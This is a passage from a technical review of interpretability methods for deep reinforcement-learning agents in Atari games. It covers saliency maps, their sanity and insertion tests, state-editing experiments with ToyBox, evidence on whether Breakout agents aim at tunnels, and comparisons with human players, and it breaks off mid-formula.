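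Greydanus and colleagues tested the agent's memory by shrinking its contents by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, but the result is compatible with the agent using its memory to track the ball.

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) provides better evidence of a fixed routine. Its fully trained A3C agent averaged the maximum 21 points in Pong. After the opening round, the agent won every point with the same shot and then retreated to the lower right corner. An agent trained for only 500,000 frames averaged 15 points, and both its moves and its Grad-CAM maps followed the ball. The repeated shot is visible in play, so the evidence for the routine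 doesn't depend on the accuracy of a heatmap.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien as the reward approached. This suggests that the agent aimed at individual aliens rather than firing at dense groups. Agents with less training focused on the shield above the cannon and seemed to fire without a target.

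In Breakout, the critic's saliency map was nearly blank until the far left of the wall suddenly became salient, and it was still salient 70 frames later. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game, but they describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Some of the abruptness may come from the saliency score, which squares the change in value. If blurring the column changes the value by 0.2 at one moment and 0.6 a little later, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.18.

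The tunnel also appeared in the critic's map, while the actor's map came to focus on the ball and paddle. So the tunnel affected how much reward the agent predicted, but this is not evidence that it affected where the agent aimed.

The method was useful for finding faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents appeared to track the cleared corridors rather than the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

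### Hint pixels and 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues also built a test where they knew what the agents should rely on. They drew a strong "expert" agent's preferred action as a small pattern of pixels at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. These agents could read the action from the pattern. Control agents saw random patterns in the same place, so they had to use the game itself.

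After three million frames, all of these agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the controls from the other agents by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly highlighted the hint pixels for the other agents but not for the controls.

This is good evidence that the method can find a strong, isolated cue. Maier and colleagues point out that the researchers verified their maps only in this case, and that the researchers had planted the feature themselves. A tiny pattern that fully determines the answer is also easy to find. The ball in Pong is harder, since the agent may use memory or the opponent's paddle instead.

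The team then showed Breakout videos of both kinds of agent to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Hint-reading agent | Control agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the hint-reading agent mainly used, 67.7% chose the ball after watching the plain video, and 67.7% chose the hint pixels after seeing the maps. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a little of the gain could come from a second look. The experiment tests whether people can read a map that is known to be right, but they might read an inaccurate map just as confidently.

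### Masking whole objects

A blurred spot has no regard for where one object ends and another begins, and a squared score can't distinguish a helpful object from a harmful one. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, addressed both problems for Q-networks. They found the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of each object, painted one object over with the background colour, and calculated

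w = Q(s, a) − Q(s<sub>o</sub>, a)

where s<sub>o</sub> is the screen without the object and a is the action the agent chose. If painting over a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man raises the Q-value from 5 to 7, then w = −2, and the ghost counts as a "bad" object. A pellet whose removal lowers the Q-value from 5 to 3 has w = +2. The squared score gives both a 2. The cost is also lower, since it grows with the number of objects and not with the size of the screen.

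Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people, using a Double DQN with extra input channels that marked the position of each kind of object. People watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second.

In the second task, participants predicted the character's next move. Those who saw the maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The map group did better on two of the ten clips and the screenshot group on one. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected the character to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to keep going down towards the pellets.

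Overall, the maps gave people no measurable advantage in predicting the agent. However, the map group saw no walls and could not always tell what each object was, so the result doesn't rule out that maps and screenshots together would help.

### A score for the chosen action

Object masking looks at one action, but removing an object may change all the Q-values equally and leave the choice as it was. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to leave out such effects. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

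P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ<sub>a</sub> exp(Q(s, a))

where â is the chosen action. The drop in this share after the change, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures specificity. It is zero if every Q-value moves by the same amount.

The other part, relevance, measures whether the change rearranges the remaining actions. The method calculates shares among those actions alone, before and after, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), so that K is 1 if nothing changed among the other actions and falls towards 0 as they change more. The final score is the harmonic mean,

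S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is low if either part is low.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and chooses the first, whose share is 0.576. The three methods score an object very differently, depending on what removing it does:

| Effect of removing the object | New Q-values | Half squared change | Object masking | SARFA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowers every Q-value by 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
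| Lowers only the chosen action | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Raises one rival action | 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

The main improvement, shown in the first row, is that the score ignores an object that affects how good the position is but not which move is best. The last row is more debatable. Puri and colleagues want a low score there because the object matters to another action, but if the object keeps that action from looking equally good, it is surely part of why the agent didn't choose that action.

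Most of their evidence comes from chess. They gave 40 players 15 puzzles each, with or without a saliency map of the pieces. Players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with the new maps, 40.8% with maps based on the blur method's score, and 24.6% with maps based on the signed difference in Q. The paper's text describes the last kind as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures, so the comparison between the older methods is doubtful.

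The chess program was Stockfish, which searches ahead and isn't a trained Q-network. The Atari comparison uses a few frames from the A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues. The new maps highlight smaller areas on those frames, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

Puri and colleagues also point out that removing things can't reveal the importance of an empty square. Breakout's tunnel is such an empty space. Its inside is already black, so covering it with a black patch doesn't change the screen, and any method that uses black patches must give it a score of zero.

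### Do the maps depend on the network's weights?

A convincing map might reflect little more than the shapes on the screen. To check this, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's weights with random ones and drawing the map again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied this test to DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They randomised one layer after another, starting from the output, and compared the maps for 1,000 states per game. They tested black patches, the blur method, SARFA, and two general methods, RISE and LIME. RISE averages the network's output over thousands of random masks, and LIME deletes groups of similar pixels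 and fits a simple linear model to the results.

Most of the maps changed a lot, but those from the blur method changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer computes the Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

Huber and colleagues blame the way the original score adds up changes over all the actions, and the arithmetic supports them. If a blur moves the hidden vector by Δh, the Q-values change by WΔh, where W holds the output weights. For m actions and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected score is

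E[½ ‖WΔh‖²] = ½ m σ² ‖Δh‖²

On average, the map shows how far each blur moves the hidden vector, whatever the weights are. This can still be informative, but it can't explain why the agent chose one action over another.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works, because Huber and colleagues use it only to find methods that don't work at all. Whether a method fails may also depend on the setting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results vary with the task and the data, and that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass a modified version.

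### Uncovering pixels in order

Two tests check whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output. In a deletion test, the researcher blanks out pixels in order of rank, and the output should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the screen starts out blank and the researcher restores the pixels in that order, so the output should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way perturbation maps are made.

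They restored 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step and measured the area under the resulting curve. They started from either a black screen or random noise. They also tracked two outputs, the Q-value of the originally chosen action (divided by its value on the full screen) and that action's advantage over the others. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Output and starting screen | Black patches | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
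|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

On a black starting screen, black patches did best for the Q-value and SARFA did best for the advantage, which fits what the two methods are designed to measure. In the examples the researchers looked at, SARFA's maps never highlighted the score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score carries some information about the state's value but little about which way to move.

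With noise, both methods did worse than a random map. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map did better than all the others on the advantage. When Huber and colleagues used grey patches instead of black ones, the Q-value result for noise in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but the result for a black screen fell from 3.08 to 0.32. They conclude that such a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one type of change.

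The large areas are suspicious. The Q-value curve ends at 1, so if the area is the curve's average height, an area of 3.08 means that the incomplete screens had, on average, about three times the predicted value of the full screen. A map may therefore score best by finding the pixels most likely to produce implausibly high predictions. The researchers also used the insertion test to choose each method's settings, which favours methods that change the screen in the same way as the test.

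Such problems also arise outside Atari. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests depend on how many pixels the researcher changes at a time and what replaces them. Some researchers who study image classifiers delete the highly ranked pixels and retrain the model to see whether it performs worse. For a game-playing agent, that would show whether the pixels are useful for learning the game, but the retrained network could be using quite different information from the original.

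### Screens that the game never draws

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise the main objection to perturbation maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They argue that the game could not have produced a screen with a blurred patch, so the network's output for it may not be meaningful.

The benchmark results partly support this objection. In Breakout, the average area for the Q-value with noise was negative for every kind of map, from −0.48 to −3.19. Breakout never takes points away, so no screen can have a negative true value. Huber and colleagues also found that their agents sometimes gave a completely blank or noisy screen a higher value than the real one.

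Greydanus and colleagues avoided grey squares because these add new edges and colours, and instead used a blur to make the ball's position less certain. But an agent has never seen a blurred ball in training, so it might interpret one as a ball in an uncertain position, as no ball at all, or as something else. Painting over an object is often more realistic. Ms. Pac-Man's maze without one of its ghosts looks much like an ordinary screen, although Pong without a paddle does not.

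Another option is to fill the gap with something plausible. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a second network to paint in the missing area, which improved three existing methods on measures including how well they located objects. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) found that generated content left fewer stray marks on the maps than blur, average colour or noise did. Both studies used photographs. For Atari, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) generates whole screens on which the agent would choose a different action. In the same study, an existing method that works directly on pixels either returned the original screen or covered it in "snow".

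*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) takes a more formal approach. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the combinations of other features that could be present. In the example Q = max(x₁, x₂), each input gets 0.5, whereas removing either one alone gives 0 because the other stands in for it. To remove a feature, one can replace it with values that occur together with the remaining features, so that the altered screen is one the game could show.

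Filling in missing parts of the screen realistically can also mislead. Suppose a Pong agent uses only the ball and ignores the opponent's paddle. If everything but that paddle is missing, a realistic filling will put the ball at about the right height, because the two move together. The Q-value then comes out nearly right, so the paddle seems to matter to the network even though the network ignores it. An unrealistic blur avoids this particular mistake, since blurring a paddle that the network ignores doesn't change its output. To separate the two cues on a realistic screen, a researcher has to change the game so that the ball and the opponent's paddle no longer move together.

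## Do the explanations hold when the game itself is changed?

An Atari game draws every screen from a stored record of its state, such as where the ball is and which bricks are left. Heatmap methods work on the finished screen and don't change this record. A researcher can instead edit the record, let the game draw the new screen and have the agent continue playing from there.

A game in state s draws the screen F(s), which the network f takes as input. Blurring a patch of the screen gives f(F(s) + δ), where δ is the change to the pixels, and usually no state of the game would produce that screen. Editing the state to s′ gives f(F(s′)), and the game then continues by its normal rules, so the researcher can see where the agent sends the ball over the next ten seconds. This can test a claim such as "the agent aims at tunnels", which is about a stretch of play rather than a single set of outputs.

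In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent could steer by either one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, separated the two by overwriting the console's memory to hold the opponent still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. A DQN that averaged 19 points in the normal game averaged −15 in this version, although the ball was just as visible and the opponent was, if anything, easier to beat.

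The DQN's moves therefore depend heavily on the opponent's paddle. It is less clear that the network uses that paddle to estimate the ball's height, as Blüml and colleagues suggest, because a motionless opponent is also unfamiliar input and could distort the Q-values in other ways. Heatmaps would probably not have raised the question, because for PPO agents they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

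Editing the state has pitfalls too. Atrey and colleagues warn against "fat-hand" changes, such as moving the player's character to a new part of a maze, which alter more than the researcher wants to test. They prefer changes such as reflecting the whole board from left to right, which preserve the relationships a player cares about. Editing can also produce a state that cannot be reached through play. Witty and colleagues propose reporting results separately for states the agent reaches itself, states that only other players reach and unreachable states. A failure in an unreachable state is weaker evidence against an agent, because the agent could not have encountered that state by playing the game.

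### A Breakout that can be edited

Foley and colleagues wrote ToyBox to make such edits easy. It contains new versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, and a program can pause any of them, export the state, change it and resume play. A few lines of code can set up a Breakout wall with one brick missing.

ToyBox imitates the original games because their source code is not public. To check the imitation, Foley and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three actor-critic methods (A2C, PPO and ACKTR) for 50 million steps. Scores and rankings were similar in ToyBox and the emulator, except in Space Invaders, where ToyBox has only the first level. The check did not include DQN.

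The Breakout tests used two PPO agents. One had trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, and the other had trained for 50 million and averaged 777 out of a possible 864. There were 30 trials for each altered board, with one life, one wall and a limit of four minutes of game time.

### Lone bricks and strange angles

The first test left a single brick on the screen. An agent that understands how the ball moves should hit that brick fairly soon, wherever it is. Foley and colleagues tried every brick in turn and recorded the median number of steps the agent needed to hit it. Some bricks took about 20 steps and others about 400, which is roughly 1 second and 27 seconds if a step is one decision. With more training, the agent hit more of the bricks quickly, but the slowest bricks still took as long.

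They had expected the times to be symmetrical, since a brick on the left is no harder to hit than its mirror image on the right. They found no obvious pattern and concluded that the agents were not particularly good at aiming at the last brick. They suggest that some bricks may rarely have been the last one left during training, or that the agents may have learned only to keep the ball in play, in which case the ball would eventually hit any brick by accident.

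The agents did much better when the ball started in an unusual direction. The researchers launched it at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, only a few of which had been starting angles in training. A horizontal launch scored nothing, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls forever. From every other angle, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall in at least one of its 30 trials.

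Average scores varied a lot and were lower for nearly vertical launches. In some of those games the agent kept hitting the ball straight up from the centre of the paddle and made no progress. The results are still good evidence that the agents' skill at returning the ball extends beyond the starts they had practised, but they aren't evidence of much more. The unfamiliar angle lasts only until the ball reaches the paddle, after which the point of contact sets the angle, as in a normal game.

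### One brick short of a tunnel

For the tunnel test, Foley and colleagues took a full wall and removed five of the six bricks in one column, leaving a single brick blocking the tunnel. They repeated this for each of the 108 bricks. An agent that exploits tunnels should hit the blocking brick quickly wherever the column is.

The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels, because the ball went to predictable places "regardless of the board configuration". The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, while the agent trained for 50 million preferred the centre. The second agent cleared the blocking brick very quickly in one central column, and somewhat more slowly in the column to its left and for some bricks at the upper left. All other positions took longer, and about the same time as each other. The median times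 again ranged from 17 to 400 steps.

By the illustrative rates used earlier, the agents gave up a lot by ignoring the nearly finished tunnel. At 0.10 bricks per decision while digging and 0.30 behind the wall, finishing a tunnel with one brick left takes 10 decisions and is worth about 28. Digging a new tunnel through six bricks takes 60 decisions and is worth about 21. An agent that recognised the nearly finished tunnel would have had a good reason to use it.

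Most of the boards, however, could not come up in ordinary play. If the rest of the wall is intact, the ball can only reach a column from below, so the lowest brick has to go first and the top brick last. Only the 18 boards with the top brick remaining were possible. The impossible boards probably don't explain the agents' poor results, since the top bricks outside their favourite areas took as long as the others.

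In the lone-brick test, agents needed 27 seconds to hit some bricks, so they may be unable to steer the ball accurately to most places. They would then fail the tunnel test even if their networks gave a high value to finishing the tunnel. The results don't show whether the agents ignore the gap or can't reach it. In either case, it would be wrong to say that they aim at tunnels in general.

The study also covers only two agents, each trained for a different length of time. Their different habits suggest that the favoured spot varies from one training run to the next, but two runs aren't enough to establish that.

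### Forty-six claims, three tests

Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox to check heatmaps, starting with a survey of how other researchers had interpreted them. The survey covered 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map, based on gradients, blurring, object masking or attention (weights that the network itself learns for parts of the screen). Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about agents, and these contained 46 claims. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent focuses on. In 40 claims (87%) they also explained the agent's behaviour, and they included a further experiment for three of the 46.

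Two of those three were Annasamy and Sycara's altered Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders screens. The third was the check by Rupprecht and colleagues that their Seaquest agent did suffocate. That claim came from generated screens, not a heatmap, so three is, if anything, an overcount. The survey did not cover relevance maps.

Atrey and colleagues also argue that some claims about agents can't be proved wrong, such as Zahavy and colleagues' claim that a DQN noticed a diver in Seaquest but mistook it for an enemy. This criticism goes a bit far, since swapping the diver for an enemy would test the claim, but Zahavy and colleagues didn't say what would count against it. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in a fixed form: certain things are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Each part then implies something about screens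 the agent hasn't seen.

### Moving the tunnel

Their own experiments used A2C agents trained for 40 million steps, with gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps drawn for each altered state. In Breakout, the map for one frame was bright around a tunnel, and the hypothesis was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and send the ball there. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel is moved.

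Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, but the brightness around the tunnel did not carry over in either case. They also slid the wall sideways a few pixels at a time, and the brightness faded as the tunnel moved left and grew as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they then moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern was still not symmetrical. They concluded that the brightness depended at least largely on the tunnel's location.

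This fits the "tunneling mode" that Greydanus and colleagues described, which appeared at the far left of the wall. In ordinary play the tunnel always appears there, so a map that responds only to that place would look the same as one that responds to tunnels anywhere in the wall.

The Breakout experiment is limited because it used altered copies of a single frame, and its results are pictures and curves without the statistics given for the other experiments. It also measured only the maps, not where the ball went. The researchers assume that an agent that has learned about tunnels would produce the same pattern for every tunnel, but a network could recognise left-hand and right-hand tunnels through different units and still aim at both. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that the map is bright because there is a tunnel, but weaker evidence against the claim that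 the agent aims at tunnels. The ToyBox test of the PPO agents is better evidence on the second claim because it measured what the agents did.

### A false score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player's character must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps often showed the score display as brightly as the character. One possible reason is that the agent uses the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game runs the same way each time.

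Atrey and colleagues tested this by falsifying the display in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at the same intervals, froze it at one value, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They recorded the agent's rewards and the brightness of the display over the first 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 games.

All four changes affected the rewards, usually because the agent died early, and the ones that made the number jump about did clear harm. The brightness of the display hardly changed. The researchers also measured how well the change in brightness tracked the change in reward at each step. These are the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

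| Change to the score display | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reset to 0 | 0.27 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Frozen | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Counting down | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Even at the largest correlation, 0.29, changes in brightness account for only about 8% of the variation in reward changes. The paper calls all but one of the object-masking results insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent. Successive steps in a game are not, so the small correlations are more informative than the p-values.

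The maps were partly right. Falsifying the score made the agent play worse, so its moves did depend on the display that the maps highlighted. This makes it more plausible that the score digits in Breakout could mislead a DQN, as Zahavy and colleagues feared. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score, because the display stayed about equally bright whether a change hurt the agent's play a lot or a little.

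### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues had also noticed that enemies near the player seemed brighter, which would suggest that the agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them. Over 1,000 frames, they compared each enemy's distance from the player with its brightness on the object-masking map. The slopes were tiny, between −0.008 and 0.004 per unit of distance, and the strongest clear correlation was −0.28, for one of the five enemies. When they then moved enemies closer to the player or farther away, the slopes were between −0.033 and 0.013, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

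The maps made by blurring gave different results, although the paper groups them with the others. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one of the five was negative with a p-value as low as 0.01. This illustrates their argument better than the object-masking result does, because a real pattern in recorded play mostly disappeared when tested directly. The gradient results for moved enemies are all exactly zero, which looks more like a measurement problem than a finding.

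Distance may also be a poor measure of danger. The researchers added the horizontal and vertical distances, which ignores the maze, so an enemy in the next passage could count as close even if every route to it was long.

Another ToyBox experiment suggests why the agent might pay little attention to how close an enemy is. Amidar's enemies seem to move in fixed loops, so an agent can learn when each passage is safe. Foley and colleagues gave an A2C agent enemies that moved in three other ways, including turning at random and chasing the player on sight. The agent still scored well early on, when the enemies were far away. When the researchers started all the enemies close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well because it jumped past them. With jumping disabled, it died quickly against every kind of enemy except the ones that followed the familiar loop. The researchers concluded that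 such agents had memorised enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", not an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but a separate experiment has to test it. Their experiments used only agents without memory, and they warn that repeated edits would not work well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier screens. They describe their choice of A2C as arbitrary, because they were testing the method of explanation rather than one type of agent. That is reasonable for a criticism of saliency maps, but it means their results can't be applied directly to DQN.

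### Can maps predict which changes hurt?

Beylier and colleagues accept this criticism and try to address it by checking their relevance maps against behaviour. When they recoloured Breakout's bricks, performance collapsed only for DQN and QR-DQN, the two algorithms whose maps assigned the most relevance to the bricks.

The design of the colour test makes its result more convincing. The researchers tested all ten agents of each algorithm after every million steps of training. They also changed the score display and the wall above it, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. That change was harmless, so the damage didn't come simply from altering a large part of the picture.

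They also tested whether the relevance profiles differ more between algorithms than between agents of the same algorithm. Their statistic is 0 if agents of different algorithms differ no more than agents of the same algorithm, and 1 if the algorithms separate completely. It was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 random shuffles. The difference between algorithms is therefore real, at least for these settings.

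The 50 fixed screens in each game came from A2C agents, some of them untrained, so they may not resemble what a DQN sees in its own games. Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis, collecting screens separately each time. The final profiles were similar, but the relevance on the ball and bricks differed for DQN and QR-DQN at some points in training.

The profiles also start from the last hidden layer rather than from the Q-value of the chosen action, so they describe everything that feeds into the output, including information that predicts future reward without affecting the next move. The drop in score shows that the bricks' appearance affects the agent's moves. Recolouring the wall left its gaps unchanged, so the drop doesn't show whether the layout of the bricks also affects the moves.

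Two other studies make the result look less general. Blüml and colleagues made every brick red, and their DQN's average score rose from 123 to 144. A newer variant, i-DQN, fell from 259 to 103. These networks receive greyscale images, so a new colour affects them only through its brightness, and the two studies may have changed the images by very different amounts.

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used a mode of the original Breakout cartridge in which the bricks are invisible until the ball hits them. DQNs trained for 50 million frames on the normal game averaged 72.5 points on it and 43.4 with hidden bricks. DQNs trained on the hidden-brick version averaged 67.6 on it. The agents trained on the normal game kept about 60% of their score when the bricks were hidden, so they could evidently return the ball without seeing the wall.

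However, those DQNs were not good at tunnelling. They averaged 72.5 points, equivalent to clearing the two lowest rows and nine bricks of the next. The experiment therefore provides evidence about catching the ball but almost none about tunnelling.

### Small changes that ruin an agent

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on many other changes that were meant to leave a game no harder or make it easier. They trained or collected agents with 200 million frames of practice on the normal games and ran 30 games per condition. These are the results for DQN on a selection of them, given as averages over the middle half of the games:

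| Game | Change | Normal score | Score after change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Breakout | Paddle and ball painted red | 123 | 4 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved 1 pixel right | 4,173 | 1,314 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels right | 4,173 | 475 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 | 19 |

The Space Invaders result is the strangest. The screen is 160 pixels wide and the DQN's input is 84, so moving the shields one pixel on the screen moves them about half a pixel in the input. Few people would notice a one-pixel shift. The score intervals are wide, but the drop in score when the shields move three pixels is far too large to be noise.

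One explanation is that the agent hides behind the shields, but an earlier test gives some reason to doubt this. When Foley and colleagues removed two or all three of the shields, their agent still preferred the same parts of the screen. A DQN may instead use the shields as landmarks for judging where its cannon is, in which case moving them slightly would shift its aim. Either explanation fits a result from Farebrother and colleagues, whose DQNs averaged 699 points in the normal game and 259 in a mode where the shields slide from side to side.

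Actor-critic agents lost much less of their score when the shields were shifted. With a three-pixel shift, PPO lost 18% and IMPALA 28%, while DQN lost 89% and i-DQN 68%. Beylier and colleagues found a similar difference in Breakout, where the Q-learning agents depended more on the fixed parts of the scene. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because IMPALA used a more complex network and the algorithms differ in several other ways. The difference is still another reason to be careful about applying results from PPO or A2C to DQN.

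Some changes to a game also ruin agents other than DQN. Painting the paddle and ball red cut PPO's Breakout score from 391 to 4. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* reports a similar collapse for A3C.

 

That 2018 paper describes an agent that scored over 400 points in normal Breakout and at most 3 on variants with the same dynamics. In *Schema Networks* (2017), an A3C agent struggled when the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen or had it hit a randomly placed target. They took this as a sign that A3C was not deliberately aiming at bricks.

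Agents don't fail at every variation. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) tested agents on the variants that Atari supplied with its games. Agents trained on standard Breakout transferred better than those in the other games, and on some "Timed Breakout" variants they beat agents trained for just as long on the variant itself. Agents may handle some variations better than others because a changed rule can leave the picture as it was, while moving or recolouring the paddle alters the part of the picture that every move depends on.

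In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, which should be easy when the cars are stopped. But if a DQN rates waiting as the best action, it will keep waiting because nothing on the screen changes. The same can happen in Breakout when it fails to launch a new ball.

In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a lost joey but can also earn points by punching monkeys. With the monkeys removed, the route to the joey was completely safe, yet the DQN scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents in this game prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. This was not apparent from their high scores in the normal game, just as it was unclear what CoinRun agents were pursuing when the coin was at the end of every level.

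### Do the agents aim at tunnels?

Agents certainly dig tunnels in Breakout, but it is doubtful that they find the place where a tunnel is easiest to finish and send the ball there. The two PPO agents in ToyBox did not do this, and the A2C agent's maps are more consistent with attention to a particular place than to tunnels in general. Neither study tested a DQN, and nobody else seems to have run the one-brick-short test on one.

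A fixed habit of sending the ball to one column is enough to explain the published evidence about DQN's tunnelling in Breakout. Every game starts with the same wall, so this habit opens a tunnel after six hits in that column. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied dug on the left, and the relevance on tunnels that Lapuschkin and colleagues measured was in the outermost columns. The habit earns the same burst of bricks as a more general tunnelling skill, so training favours it for the same reasons. Training also includes almost no screens on which the habit is a mistake, so it doesn't push the network to learn the more general skill.

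DQN could still differ from PPO. It relies more on the bricks, which might mean that it responds to gaps that PPO ignores, or only that it is easier to confuse. Without a direct test, a habit seems the more likely explanation, since it is simpler and was sufficient in training.

A direct test would have to separate aiming from habit. For each column c, one could measure

A(c) = P(ball goes to c | column c is one brick short) − P(ball goes to c | wall intact)

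Suppose an agent sends half its shots to the leftmost column whatever the wall looks like. It would quickly finish a tunnel there and would seem on video to be aiming, but A(c) would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An agent that aims at tunnels would have a positive A(c) in every column it can hit. Trained DQNs are publicly available, and the console's memory can be overwritten, so the test might not need a rebuilt game.

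If a DQN failed, the next step would be to train one on walls that start with a gap in a random place. A habit would no longer work, so the result would show whether the method can learn to aim when the game requires it.

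## Do agents and human players rely on the same things?

People cope well with most of the altered games on which trained agents do badly. Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online and gave each one of 15 Atari games. They practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played an altered version for 15. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chased the player in the altered version, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The deep agents did much worse on most of the altered games, and even IMPALA, which coped best, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

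People had one advantage in the test because they could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. But a few minutes of learning probably explains little of the gap when the change is as small as a new colour.

These results suggest that people and agents rely on different things, but studies that compare them more directly, using eye movements and brain scans, report similarities.

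### Human gaze and saliency maps

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' saliency maps with records of where expert players looked. The experts played almost frame by frame, because eye movements at the normal speed were rushed and inaccurate. With time to think, they scored about 35 times as much as the human players in earlier research.

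Agents and human experts reach different screens, so the researchers trained a network to predict where an expert would look on any screen. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on held-out recordings of the same games. The study used five PPO agents for each of six games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. The researchers made the agents' saliency maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, using 100 screens per game.

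They used two measures of similarity. One is the ordinary correlation between the two maps, pixel by pixel. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which t-SNE also uses,

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P)

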